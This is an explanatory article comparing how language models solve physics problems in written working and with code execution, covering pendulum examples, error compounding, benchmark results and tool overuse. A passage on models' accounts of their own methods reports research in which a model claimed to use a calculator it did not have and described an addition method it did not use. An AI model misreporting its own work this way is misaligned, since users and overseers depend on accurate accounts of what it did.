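# Language models doing physics calculations with and without code execution: how they differ and how to test it

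## Two ways for a model to calculate

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. It can calculate the numerical answer to a physics problem in two ways. In a written calculation, it does the arithmetic line by line in its own text, as a student does on paper. In delegation, it passes part of the work to a code interpreter, a tool that runs a short program the model has written, usually in Python, and returns the output.

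Both methods often give the same answer, and a reader who sees only that answer may not be able to tell which one the model used. But their errors arise at different steps, and a test that allows a code interpreter measures a slightly different ability from a test that forbids one.

### The parts of a physics calculation

Solving a textbook physics problem takes four steps. The solver chooses the physical law and idealisations that apply (such as no friction or a point mass), then derives a formula for the wanted quantity. The solver then evaluates the formula with the given numbers and checks that the result has the right units and a sensible size.

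Dan, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Symbolic or Numerical?*, work through a small example. A shipper pushes a 14 kg crate 0.50 m across a concrete floor with a force of 40 N, while the crate slows from 0.60 to 0.20 m/s. The problem is to find how much thermal energy the crate and floor gain. Conservation of energy gives ΔE = Fd − ½m(v² − v₀²), which is 20 + 2.24 joules, or 22 J after rounding. One solution keeps the symbols until the last line, while another puts in numbers at once, finding 20 J of work and a −2.2 J change in kinetic energy, and gets the same 22 J. The units are right, since newtons times metres make joules, and the thermal energy exceeds the work by the kinetic energy the crate lost, as it should.

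Code is most naturally suited to evaluation, but it can also do much of the derivation. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, rearranges equations and integrates expressions symbolically, and a numerical solver can make the derivation unnecessary by stepping an equation of motion forward in time. A program can also check units if the model includes them in the code. The model still has to choose the physical law, because it makes that choice when it writes the program. If it wrongly sets the crate's thermal energy equal to Fd, the program will print 20 J without an error message.

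Dan and colleagues ran several models without tools on 193 problems from SciBench, a benchmark of college textbook questions, and used a language model to sort the wrong solutions by type. For DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, it counted 36 failures to break the problem into the right steps, 10 wrong or missing assumptions and 17 errors in calculation, the part that code handles best. For DeepSeek-R1, which the same company trained to reason at length, the counts were 7, 6 and 6. On these figures, perfect arithmetic would have prevented only about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's errors in the three categories and about a third of DeepSeek-R1's. Automatic sorting of this kind is rough, and both models are now old.

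### Tokens, chains of thought and tool calls

A language model writes one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models. In training, the model learns to predict how a text continues. To answer a question, the software computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and this randomness is one reason the same question can produce different digits when asked twice.

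As it writes, the model can refer back to the text in its context window, which consists of the question, its own words so far, and anything other software has put there. It does written calculations the same way. The model produces the digits of 2.006 as tokens, which then become input for the next line. If a digit is wrong, the next line starts from the wrong number.

A reasoning model writes out a long working, called its chain of thought, in ordinary text before it answers the user. OpenAI trains its models to do this by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. *What is reasoning* shows how special markers in the output of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models separate the working from the final answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the working can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and the company's programming interface returns at most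 a summary of it. A model can therefore write out a calculation that the user never sees.

Running code needs help from outside. Anthropic's *How tool use works* is blunt on the point: the model never runs anything on its own. The software around the model, known as the harness, supplies the prompt, connects the tools and records what happens. A calculation with a code interpreter goes like this:

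1. The harness sends the model the problem, along with a description of the interpreter.
2. The model emits a structured request that contains a program, where it might have emitted an answer.
3. The harness, or a server belonging to the model's developer, runs the program in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems.
4. The output goes back into the context, and the model continues writing from there. It may answer, or it may send another program.

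Step 4 can repeat many times. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a model that rewrites a failing program and runs it again until it succeeds. Step 2 is optional by default. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the model determines whether to use a tool, unless the developer forces or forbids a call. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes models that use Python in the middle of their chain of thought, so a single solution may mix arithmetic done in text with arithmetic done in code.

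A session is one conversation with its own context, memory and interpreter state, which is the variables and files that earlier programs left behind. Anthropic's *Tools and environments* describes a Python process that keeps variables in memory between steps of a session. Other set-ups clear them sooner. With Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, each request gets a new container (the sandbox in which the code runs) unless the developer asks for an earlier one, while OpenAI discards a container's data after 20 minutes without use. Leftover variables can spoil a test. If one problem sets g to 9.8 and the next asks for 9.81, the old value can change the second answer.

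### One pendulum, worked both ways

A pendulum 1 m long is released from rest at 60 degrees from the vertical, with g = 9.81 m/s². What is its period, the time for one full swing out and back?

Most people who remember a formula for the period of a pendulum remember T₀ = 2π√(L/g), which gives 2.006 s. The formula assumes that the sine of the angle equals the angle in radians. At 60 degrees, the angle is 1.047 radians and its sine is 0.866, so the approximation is poor. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, point out that T₀ is too short at every amplitude and that its error passes 0.5% at about 16 degrees. A solver who stops at 2.006 s has done the arithmetic correctly but chosen an unsuitable approximation.

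The exact result takes some derivation, and Lima and Arun get there from conservation of energy. The height that the bob has lost fixes its speed at each angle θ:

(dθ/dt)² = (2g/L)(cos θ − cos θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting angle. Adding up the time over a quarter of a swing, and then changing variables to remove an infinity at the turning point, leads to

T = 4√(L/g) · K(k), with k = sin(θ₀/2)

Here K(k) is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, the integral of 1/√(1 − k² sin²φ) as φ runs from 0 to π/2. For a release at 60 degrees, k = sin 30° = 1/2. No finite combination of elementary functions equals this integral, a fact that Villarino (2012), in *The AGM Simple Pendulum*, traces to a theorem Joseph Liouville proved in 1834. The solver therefore has to approximate it, and how it does so depends on whether it can run code.

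In a written calculation the usual approach is a series. Villarino gives it as

T = T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

with the angle in radians. The square of 1.0472 is 1.0966, so the first correction is 0.0685 and the period becomes 2.144 s. The fourth power is 1.2026, the second correction is 0.0043, and the period rises to 2.152 s. There is also a series in powers of k, which begins 1 + k²/4 + 9k⁴/64. With k equal to one half the fractions are pleasant to work with, but the first terms get less far: 2.131 s with one correction and 2.149 s with two.

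With a code interpreter, the model can write a few lines that call a ready-made function from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing:

```python
from math import sin, sqrt, radians
from scipy.special import ellipk

L, g, angle = 1.0, 9.81, 60
k = sin(radians(angle) / 2)
print(4 * sqrt(L / g) * ellipk(k**2))
```

The program, not the model, evaluates the integral and does the multiplication. It prints a number that begins 2.15287, or 2.153 s when rounded. The model still had to recognize that the answer is an elliptic integral, identify k, and give `ellipk` the right argument.

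The value in those brackets is easy to get wrong because physics texts tend to write the integral as a function of k, whereas the SciPy function takes m, which is k². The library's documentation warns readers to choose the correct parameter. The correct call here is `ellipk(0.25)`. A model that copies k straight from the formula writes `ellipk(0.5)`, and the program returns 2.368 s, which is 10% too long.

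| Method | Period (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Small-angle formula | 2.006 | −6.8% |
| Series in k, one correction | 2.131 | −1.0% |
| Series in θ₀, one correction | 2.144 | −0.4% |
| Series in k, two corrections | 2.149 | −0.2% |
| Series in θ₀, two corrections | 2.152 | −0.03% |
| Elliptic integral, `ellipk(0.25)` | 2.153 | none |
| Elliptic integral, `ellipk(0.5)` | 2.368 | +10.0% |

The wrong call is hard to catch with the usual checks. The units are right, the result is longer than the small-angle value, as it should be, and 2.4 s is a believable period for a pendulum of this length. It would be the correct period if the pendulum were released at 90 degrees, where k² is one half. Testing the program on a tiny swing would not show the mistake either, because k and k² both approach zero and the program returns T₀ whichever one it uses. Comparing the result with two terms of the series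 would reveal the error.

A program makes it easy to confuse k with m and hard to notice the mistake, because the right and wrong lines differ only by `**2`, though a person reading K from a printed table could also confuse them. Forgetting to convert degrees to radians is also harder to notice in a program. In the written series, it makes the first correction 60²/16, or 225, and the period more than seven minutes, which is obviously wrong. In the program, leaving out `radians` gives 4.17 s, which is nearly double the true value but might get past a careless reader.

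A model can also make mistakes in written work, such as dropping a digit when it squares 1.0472, misremembering the 3072, or stopping the series a term too early. An answer of 2.144 s almost certainly comes from stopping the θ₀ series after one correction, while 2.368 s probably comes from a program given the wrong argument. An answer with ten correct decimals probably comes from a program too.

Digits like these only hint at how a model got its answer. Rounded to three figures, the series with two corrections and the exact integral both give 2.15 s. The value of K for k = ½ may also have been in the model's training text, in which case the model could write it down without calculating it. A method that Villarino credits to Gauss also gives the exact value quickly on a pocket calculator. It starts with 1 and cos 30°, or 0.86603, and replaces them with their average, 0.93301, and the square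 root of their product, 0.93060. The average of those two is 0.93181, and T₀ divided by that number is 2.1529 s, the same as the program's output to five figures.

A physicist who reads "2.15 s" in a model's answer cannot tell from the number whether the model ran code, and has to find out some other way. It is also unclear whether access to an interpreter changed the physics. Without one, the model might have used the small-angle formula instead of deriving the same integral. A model with an interpreter might also have skipped the derivation and passed the equation of motion to a solver. The same uncertainty affects benchmarks, which combine hundreds of such answers into a single percentage. That percentage could reflect the model's grasp of physics, its arithmetic, or the joint performance of a model and a computer.

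## Why running code gives different results from calculating in text

A physics solution may contain dozens of small calculations, and a model working in text can get any of them wrong. A computer running a correct program almost never makes an arithmetic mistake. A code interpreter should therefore help more on problems that need more arithmetic, provided the program is correct.

### How errors build up

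Suppose a written calculation has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and errors in different steps are independent. The chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. A model that gets 99.5% of steps right completes a 40-step calculation correctly about 82% of the time, while one that gets 98% right does so about 45% of the time. The first model solves almost twice as many 40-step problems as the second, even though a test of single steps would show little difference between them.

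The same formula gives the length of calculation a model can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as H = ln s / ln p, where p is the model's accuracy on each step and H is the number of steps at which its success rate falls to s. A model that gets 98% of steps right can go 34 steps before its chance of success falls to 50%, and one that gets 99.5% right can go 138.

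The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without writing out intermediate steps. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

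Part of the explanation is that errors in a model's earlier answers make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues rewrote models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose, even in larger models. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which turns them into reasoning models, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern of errors, or that removing earlier reasoning from the context may have let them handle each turn independently.

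If mistakes come in clusters, pⁿ underestimates the share of problems solved without a mistake for a given average error rate. Suppose a model makes 80 mistakes across 100 problems of 40 steps each, so that 2% of steps are wrong. If the mistakes are scattered at random, about 45 problems have none. If they come in groups of four, each within a single problem, at least 80 problems have none, because the 20 groups can affect at most 20 problems.

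Steps also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) is a reply to the argument that a 1% error rate per token leaves a 100-token text correct only 37% of the time. It proposes two error rates, a high one for a few key tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k of the n tokens are key. The same idea applies to the steps of a physics solution, where choosing a sign or converting a unit is riskier than copying a number. With four key steps at a 5% error rate and 36 routine ones at 0.1%, the solution is right 79% of the time. Adding 40 more routine steps lowers that only to 75%, whereas a single error rate matched to the first figure would predict 62%.

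Reasoning models also go back and correct mistakes. If a model with a 2% error rate catches half its errors before they affect the result, its success rate over 40 steps rises from 45% to 67%. In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest sum each model could complete in a single reply at least 80% of the time. Several large models that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps reached no more than six numbers. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Newer models have since replaced all three, so long chains of easy arithmetic are a smaller obstacle than they were. But these were sums of two-digit integers, and physics problems require products and roots of numbers with more digits.

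### How models do arithmetic internally

A language model learns arithmetic from training on text rather than having a built-in adding circuit, and the methods it learns are unlike those taught in school.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer at once. It uses two paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. The last-digit component also becomes active in other tasks, such as predicting a journal volume's publication year from its volume number.

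In a related study, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, which records both a number's size and its position in repeating cycles such as the last digit. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, somewhat like adding hours by turning the hand of a clock.

A model normally writes the leading digits of a sum before the digits that decide whether there is a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that the tested models look only one digit ahead. This is usually enough for adding two numbers. In 348 + 256, however, the tens digits add to 9, so the hundreds digit is 5 or 6 depending on the units, two places away. Sums of several numbers cause more trouble because their carries are more complicated.

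Multiplication is harder. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four, and didn't let them write out intermediate steps. Overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%, and it fell as the number of carries rose. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 93% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

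An error of that size matters in physics because it is hard to notice. A product that is off by 1% has the right units and a plausible magnitude, and it may pass a marker who accepts answers within 5%. However, these were very small models answering without showing intermediate steps, and a large model that writes out the partial products will do much better.

Researchers still disagree about how language models do arithmetic. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a split between studies that find models use collections of rules of thumb and studies that find they use something closer to a digit-by-digit procedure.

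### What models write about their own methods

When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But when they traced its computation, they found no sign of this method. This is probably because the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, while its way of doing sums developed separately in training.

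In another of their examples, the same model was asked for the cosine of a large number and wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the tracing suggested that it had guessed. So a model's statement that it ran a computation is weak evidence that it did.

Later findings are more mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training can make models' explanations more accurate, given that they sometimes misdescribe what determined the models' decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanation helps other models predict its behaviour. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour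 with those behind the model's report of it. In models trained on a decision task, it found evidence that accurate reports share a cause with the behaviour they describe.

An explanation can therefore help predict what a model will decide. But these results do not show that an explanation accurately describes how the model carried a digit, so they do not contradict the addition example.

Later lines of a solution build on its earlier written steps, which makes those steps different from an explanation given afterwards. A reader can check whether a step such as 1.0472² = 1.0966 is correct, but the text does not show how the model got 1.0966.

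### Prose, simulated code and executed code

In program-aided prompting, which dates from 2022 and 2023, a model writes its reasoning as a program and an interpreter does the arithmetic. A well-known early version is PAL (program-aided language models), by Luyu Gao and colleagues.

Comparing a program-aided model with one that reasons in prose changes two things at once. The model expresses its plan in code, which might make the plan clearer, and a computer carries the plan out. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two by adding a condition in between:

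- **Prose:** the model reasons in ordinary language, with code forbidden, and gives an answer.
- **Simulated code:** the model writes a Python program, then works through it in text and gives the answer it arrives at.
- **Executed code:** Python runs the program from the simulated-code condition, and its output is the answer.

A model states its plan differently in prose and in simulated code, but it does the arithmetic itself in both. Simulated and executed code use the same program, so any difference between their results comes from whether the model or an interpreter carries it out.

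The test had 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, searching strings, finding routes through networks and hard optimisation puzzles. Six models each tried 1,113 problems from these tasks three times with each method, for 20,034 trials per method. Accuracy was 17.21% in prose, 17.37% with simulated code and 48.84% with executed code. The difference between prose and simulated code was too small to distinguish from chance.

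| Model | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 23.6% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7% | 20.5% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Codestral 2508 | 15.0% | 15.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1% | 12.9% | 49.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7% | 13.2% | 42.1% |

All six models gained at least 23 points when Python ran their programs, but their ranking changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from first in prose to fifth with executed code, while Codestral, a model specialised for programming, rose from fourth to first.

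A short derivation shows where the gain comes from. Let C be the event that a model's program gives the right answer when Python runs it. The accuracy of executed code is then P(C). Simulation can reach the right answer in two ways: the program is good and the model follows it correctly, or the program is bad and the model gets the right answer anyway. Write e for the chance that simulation fails on a good program, and r for the chance that it succeeds despite a bad one. Then

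accuracy of simulation = P(C)(1 − e) + (1 − P(C)) r

and subtracting this from P(C) gives

advantage of execution = P(C) e − (1 − P(C)) r

The first term is the share of trials in which Python was right and the simulation wrong, which Tong and colleagues measured at 33.08%. The second is the share in which the simulation was right and Python wrong, which was 1.61%. The difference is 31.47 points, exactly the gap between 48.84% and 17.37%. The remaining trials follow by subtraction:

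| | Simulation right | Simulation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python right | 15.76% | 33.08% | 48.84% |
| Python wrong | 1.61% | 49.55% | 51.16% |
| Total | 17.37% | 82.63% | 100% |

The table also gives e and r. Models wrote a good program in 48.84% of all trials but failed to simulate it correctly in 33.08% of all trials, so e is about 68%. Under the simple pⁿ formula, a model with 98% accuracy per step would fail at that rate on a 56-step calculation. The value of r is only about 3%, and even that may overstate how often working through a bad program exposes its faults, since a model can ignore its program and answer from the question.

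Of the execution failures that Tong and colleagues classified, 70% were programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, 12% were crashes, 9% were syntax errors and 9% were programs that ran out of time. Each program ran only once, and the model had no chance to repair it. A second attempt, which an ordinary code interpreter allows, would probably fix some of the programs that crashed, but it would help less with those that printed a wrong number, as the pendulum program did when it was given k instead of k².

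Writing the plan as code may have made so little difference by itself because models use the same neurons, their basic computing units, for arithmetic in code and in prose. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama 3 models on the same arithmetic problems written as bare symbols, word problems and Python code. A small set of shared neurons did the arithmetic in all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed it in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. If simulated code relies on the same neurons as prose, it should produce the same arithmetic mistakes. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiment covered only small models and answers short enough to fit in one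 token.

As another test, Tong and colleagues translated the models' programs back into prose and gave the translations to the models as reasoning. In the main test, accuracy was not significantly different from accuracy with the models' original prose. In a follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5, the translations helped but were always worse than the original prose. The model scored 33% with the question alone, between 42% and 50% with translated code, depending on how many examples the translator had seen, and 56% with its original prose. The translation may have lost information, or the original prose may have held useful information that the code did not.

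### How far the result carries over to physics

The 31-point gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Ten of the 40 tasks scored zero with all three methods. Some of these involve sorting, which is trivial for Python, so their zeros may come from the answer format or the scoring rather than the models. Excluding the sorting tasks would raise the gap to about 35 points. But six very hard optimisation and routing tasks account for more than half of the gap. The three plain arithmetic tasks are the closest to the last stage of a physics problem, and accuracy on them rose from 46% in prose to 86% with executed code.

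The six models were also well below the frontier, even in June 2026. Tong and colleagues ran two stronger models on a subset of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 43% in prose, 41% with simulated code and 54% with executed code, a much smaller gain than the six models showed. But the score for executed code covers only 324 trials, while the other two cover 350. Counting the 26 missing trials as failures lowers it to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53% in prose, 73% with simulated code and 78% with executed code, but these scores cannot be compared because they cover 330, 158 and 138 trials. The GPT-5.4 results fit the finding that reasoning models can carry out long procedures in text much more reliably than older models.

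These tasks differ from physics problems mainly in that they come with a clear procedure or goal, so the solver doesn't have to decide whether friction matters or energy is conserved. The formula for the advantage of execution still holds for physics problems, but a program based on the wrong law falls outside C. Suppose 80% of a model's programs would give the right answer to a set of physics problems, and the model would get one in ten of those wrong if it did the arithmetic in text. Execution can then add at most 8 percentage points.

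### Which operations benefit

Some calculations need only a calculator, while others need a program that can repeat steps and store results. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, compared the two. Their benchmark generates new problems for 44 tasks, so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. They tested models with no tools, with a calculator that could do basic arithmetic, powers and square roots, and with a Python interpreter. These are some of the results for GPT-5:

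| Task | No tools | Calculator | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 82.4% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| Division | 78.6% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Mean of a list | 84.2% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Geometric sequence | 54.2% | 78.4% | 76.8% |
| Fibonacci sequence | 58.4% | 72.6% | 84.2% |
| Sorting | 87.2% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 34.2% | 35.1% | 78.4% |
| Sudoku (9 × 9) | 12.3% | 12.8% | 67.2% |

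A calculator helped as much as Python with multiplication and division, but it hardly helped with sorting, Sudoku or the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs under strict rules. These tasks are difficult because the model has to keep track of a situation that changes many times, even though each step is easy to calculate. A program keeps track of the situation by storing it in a variable.

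In one of the Sudoku transcripts, a small Qwen3 model in thinking mode filled in 28 of 45 empty cells correctly, then reached a cell with two possible values and tried both. When it later found a contradiction, it could no longer distinguish the certain entries from those that belonged to the guess. A program would have saved the grid in a variable before guessing and restored it when the guess failed.

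The exact gain on the hardest tasks is uncertain. GPT-5's no-tools scores on the ten tasks in the hard group average 37.6%, but Srivastava and colleagues report 50.3% for the group. With Python, both figures are about 67%. The average gain from Python is therefore about 30 points or 17, depending on which no-tools figure is right. The contrast between the calculator and Python holds with either figure.

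Python also helps only if the model can write correct code. Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-5 wrote correct code 91% of the time, while Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, did so 37% of the time.

Many textbook physics problems end in a formula made of products, quotients, powers and roots. For these, a scientific calculator should give a model most of the benefit of a code interpreter. But problems that need numerical simulation, like the Tower of Hanoi, require applying a simple rule over and over. Following a pendulum through 1,000 short time intervals, with ten operations in each, takes 10,000 operations. If a model made an average of one uncorrected error per 10,000 operations, its written calculation would be free of mistakes only 37% of the time, and it would fill many pages. A program does the same work in a fraction of a second.

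## When models choose to run code

A program can improve a calculation only if the model writes one. In ordinary use the model decides whether to do so, whereas in most of the experiments described so far the researchers decided. Watching what a model does is a more reliable way to learn which problems it will use code for than asking it, because models' statements about needing a tool do not always match their tool calls.

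### Call rate, overuse and underuse

The simplest measure is the call rate, the share of problems on which the model runs code at least once. Testers measure it in the tools-offered condition, where the model has a code interpreter and can choose whether to use it.

The call rate does not show whether the model ran code on the right problems. To find that out, the tester also needs results from a no-tools condition, with no interpreter connected, and from a tools-required condition, in which the model must run code before it answers. Two more rates can then be calculated:

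overuse = P(call | solved without tools)

underuse = P(no call | solved only with tools)

Overuse is the share of problems on which a model runs code, among those it can solve without code. Underuse is the share on which it runs no code, among those it can solve only with code.

Here is an invented example with 100 problems and two models of equal ability:

| | Problems | Model A runs code | Model B runs code |
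|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without tools | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Solved only with tools | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Not solved either way | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Models A and B both run code on 50% of problems. Model A runs code on 33% of the problems it could solve without it (overuse) and doesn't run code on 17% of the problems it needs it for (underuse). Model B's overuse is 67% and its underuse is 83%. If needless calls do no harm, A will solve 85 problems and B only 65.

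*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested when models choose to use a tool, in this case web search. Seven models had to describe 500 named entities and could search if they chose to. The share of questions on which they searched ranged from 0% for a Mistral model to 100% for a small Llama model. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% and scored 0.85, the same as with no search. If it had searched only on the questions where search improved its result, it would have searched on 39% and scored 0.94. That 0.94 is a little too high, because some results were better only by chance. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have but gained nothing, which suggests that it often searched on the wrong questions.

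Papers define overuse differently. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of needless calls by the total number of problems, including those the model cannot solve unaided. By this definition, model A's overuse is 20% and model B's is 40%.

### Why one run is not enough

A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts will look capable in one run and incapable in another. The tester therefore has to repeat the no-tools run and decide how many successes count as "solved".

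In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran each problem ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. This rule is strict, because a model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) used eight runs and called a problem simple if the model got at least half of them right. A problem that a model solves seven times in ten needs a tool under the first rule but is simple under the second.

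Cheng and colleagues gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems and the option of a calculator. Their counts yield all three rates:

| Model | Call rate | Overuse | Underuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 45% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18% | 15% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 14% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 31% | 75% |

Underuse here means skipping the calculator on any problem that the model failed at least once, whether or not the calculator would have fixed the error, though for plain arithmetic it usually should. Three of the four models skipped it on most such problems. Llama-3.2-3B did worse than random choice would have, using the calculator on 25% of the problems it sometimes failed and 31% of those it always got right.

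### How often models run code they do not need

In an early pilot study, Qian and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with and without tools on the test questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Llama's rate of tool overuse was above 50% even by their definition, so its rate among the problems it could solve unaided was at least as high. They also tested two agent systems built on GPT models, XAgent and AgentGPT, on 50 GSM8K questions that needed no tools, and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent still used Python 7 times and the file system 35 times, and AgentGPT used Python 16 times. Both took about ten times as long as GPT alone.

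Zeng and colleagues tested newer models with a Python interpreter. On the simple GSM8K problems, models made an average of 0.93 calls each, and most of them became less accurate. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 98.0% to 86.5%.

Part of that fall may come from the method. The same eight runs appear to have both sorted the problems and supplied the no-tools scores, which favours problems on which the model was lucky. Suppose a model solves a problem exactly half the time. The problem counts as simple if at least four of the eight runs succeed, and when that happens the average score is 61%. Eight new runs would bring it back to about 50% with no tool involved. Combining the simple and complex problems removes this bias. These figures combine them in proportion to their numbers:

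| Model | Calls per simple problem | Simple problems, without → with Python | All 1,319 problems, without → with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 95.3% → 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 98.0% → 86.5% | 85.2% → 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 96.3% → 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 99.2% → 97.6% | 96.1% → 94.6% |

All four models still lost accuracy, but Gemini's loss shrinks from 11.5 points to 2.2 because Python helped it with the harder problems.

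Some of the other results look like faults in the test harness. Without tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 36% on all the GSM8K problems, which is implausibly low for grade-school maths. Zeng and colleagues also used problems from the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. On the 50 that GPT-5.2 found simple, its accuracy fell from 99.75% without tools to 52.25% with Python. Yet *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the older o4-mini scored 98.4% and 99.5% with tools on the 2024 and 2025 contests. The evidence that models make needless tool calls is therefore stronger than the evidence that these calls make their answers worse.

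To see whether models called Python more often on problems they were less able to solve without it, Zeng and colleagues ran each problem 1,024 times without tools and compared the success rate with the number of calls the model made when it had Python. They found no consistent relationship. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem when its success rate without tools was above 90%, and often made none when that rate was below 20%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge what they can do by themselves, but a habit learned in training could produce the same pattern.

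### When a call is worth making

A high overuse rate does not prove that a model is choosing badly. Running code costs time and money, but it may also prevent a mistake. Zeng and colleagues express the trade-off as a rule. A call is worthwhile if

P(right with a call) − P(right without) > extra cost of the call / value of a right answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each code call carries a penalty of 0.01 points. If a model solves a hard integral 40% of the time in text and 90% of the time with SciPy, the call gains 0.50 points on average, fifty times the penalty. For a one-line substitution, such as putting 14 kg and 0.60 m/s into ½mv², the call might raise the chance of a right answer only from 99.5% to 99.9%. That gain of 0.004 points is smaller than the penalty, so the model should do the calculation in text. If a right answer were worth ten times as much, perhaps because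 someone will build equipment from it, the call would be worth making.

Small error rates also add up over many steps. The earlier model with 99.5% accuracy per step completed only 82% of its 40-step calculations, while one program can do all forty steps in a single call. The half-right rule counts that call as overuse, even though it is sensible, because the model solves such problems more than half the time without tools. Under the ten-run rule, the same problem has an 87% chance of counting as one that needs a tool. A report of overuse is therefore hard to interpret without the rule used to define it.

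### How training forms the habit

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers doesn't penalize calls, so the right-hand side of the rule is zero and any improvement in accuracy justifies a call.

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in two stages. They first took written solutions to maths problems, replaced calculations with code and its output where code would help, and trained the model to imitate the edited solutions. Then they let it solve problems with a working interpreter, with a reward of +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The reward did not depend on how many times the model ran code.

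By the end of training, nearly 98% of the model's AIME solutions contained code. Compared with the start of training, the code came earlier in the solution and was almost five times as long, while the whole response was about 40% shorter. The model scored 67% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model, trained to reason only in text, scored 40% after more than twice as many training steps.

Python was less useful on easy problems. Zeng and colleagues trained their own copy of this model, and it called Python about three times on each simple GSM8K problem. Its accuracy on all of GSM8K was about 89% with Python and 95% without. But Feng and colleagues report 95.9% with Python for the original model, so the copy's lower accuracy with Python may be partly due to differences between the two models.

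Zeng and colleagues also counted calls during training. With a reward for correct answers alone, a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per AIME problem to 6.8. They then continued training with a different reward. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, the correct attempts with the fewest calls earned the full reward, and other correct attempts lost 0.05 per call. The table gives accuracy, with rounds of calls per problem in brackets:

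| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
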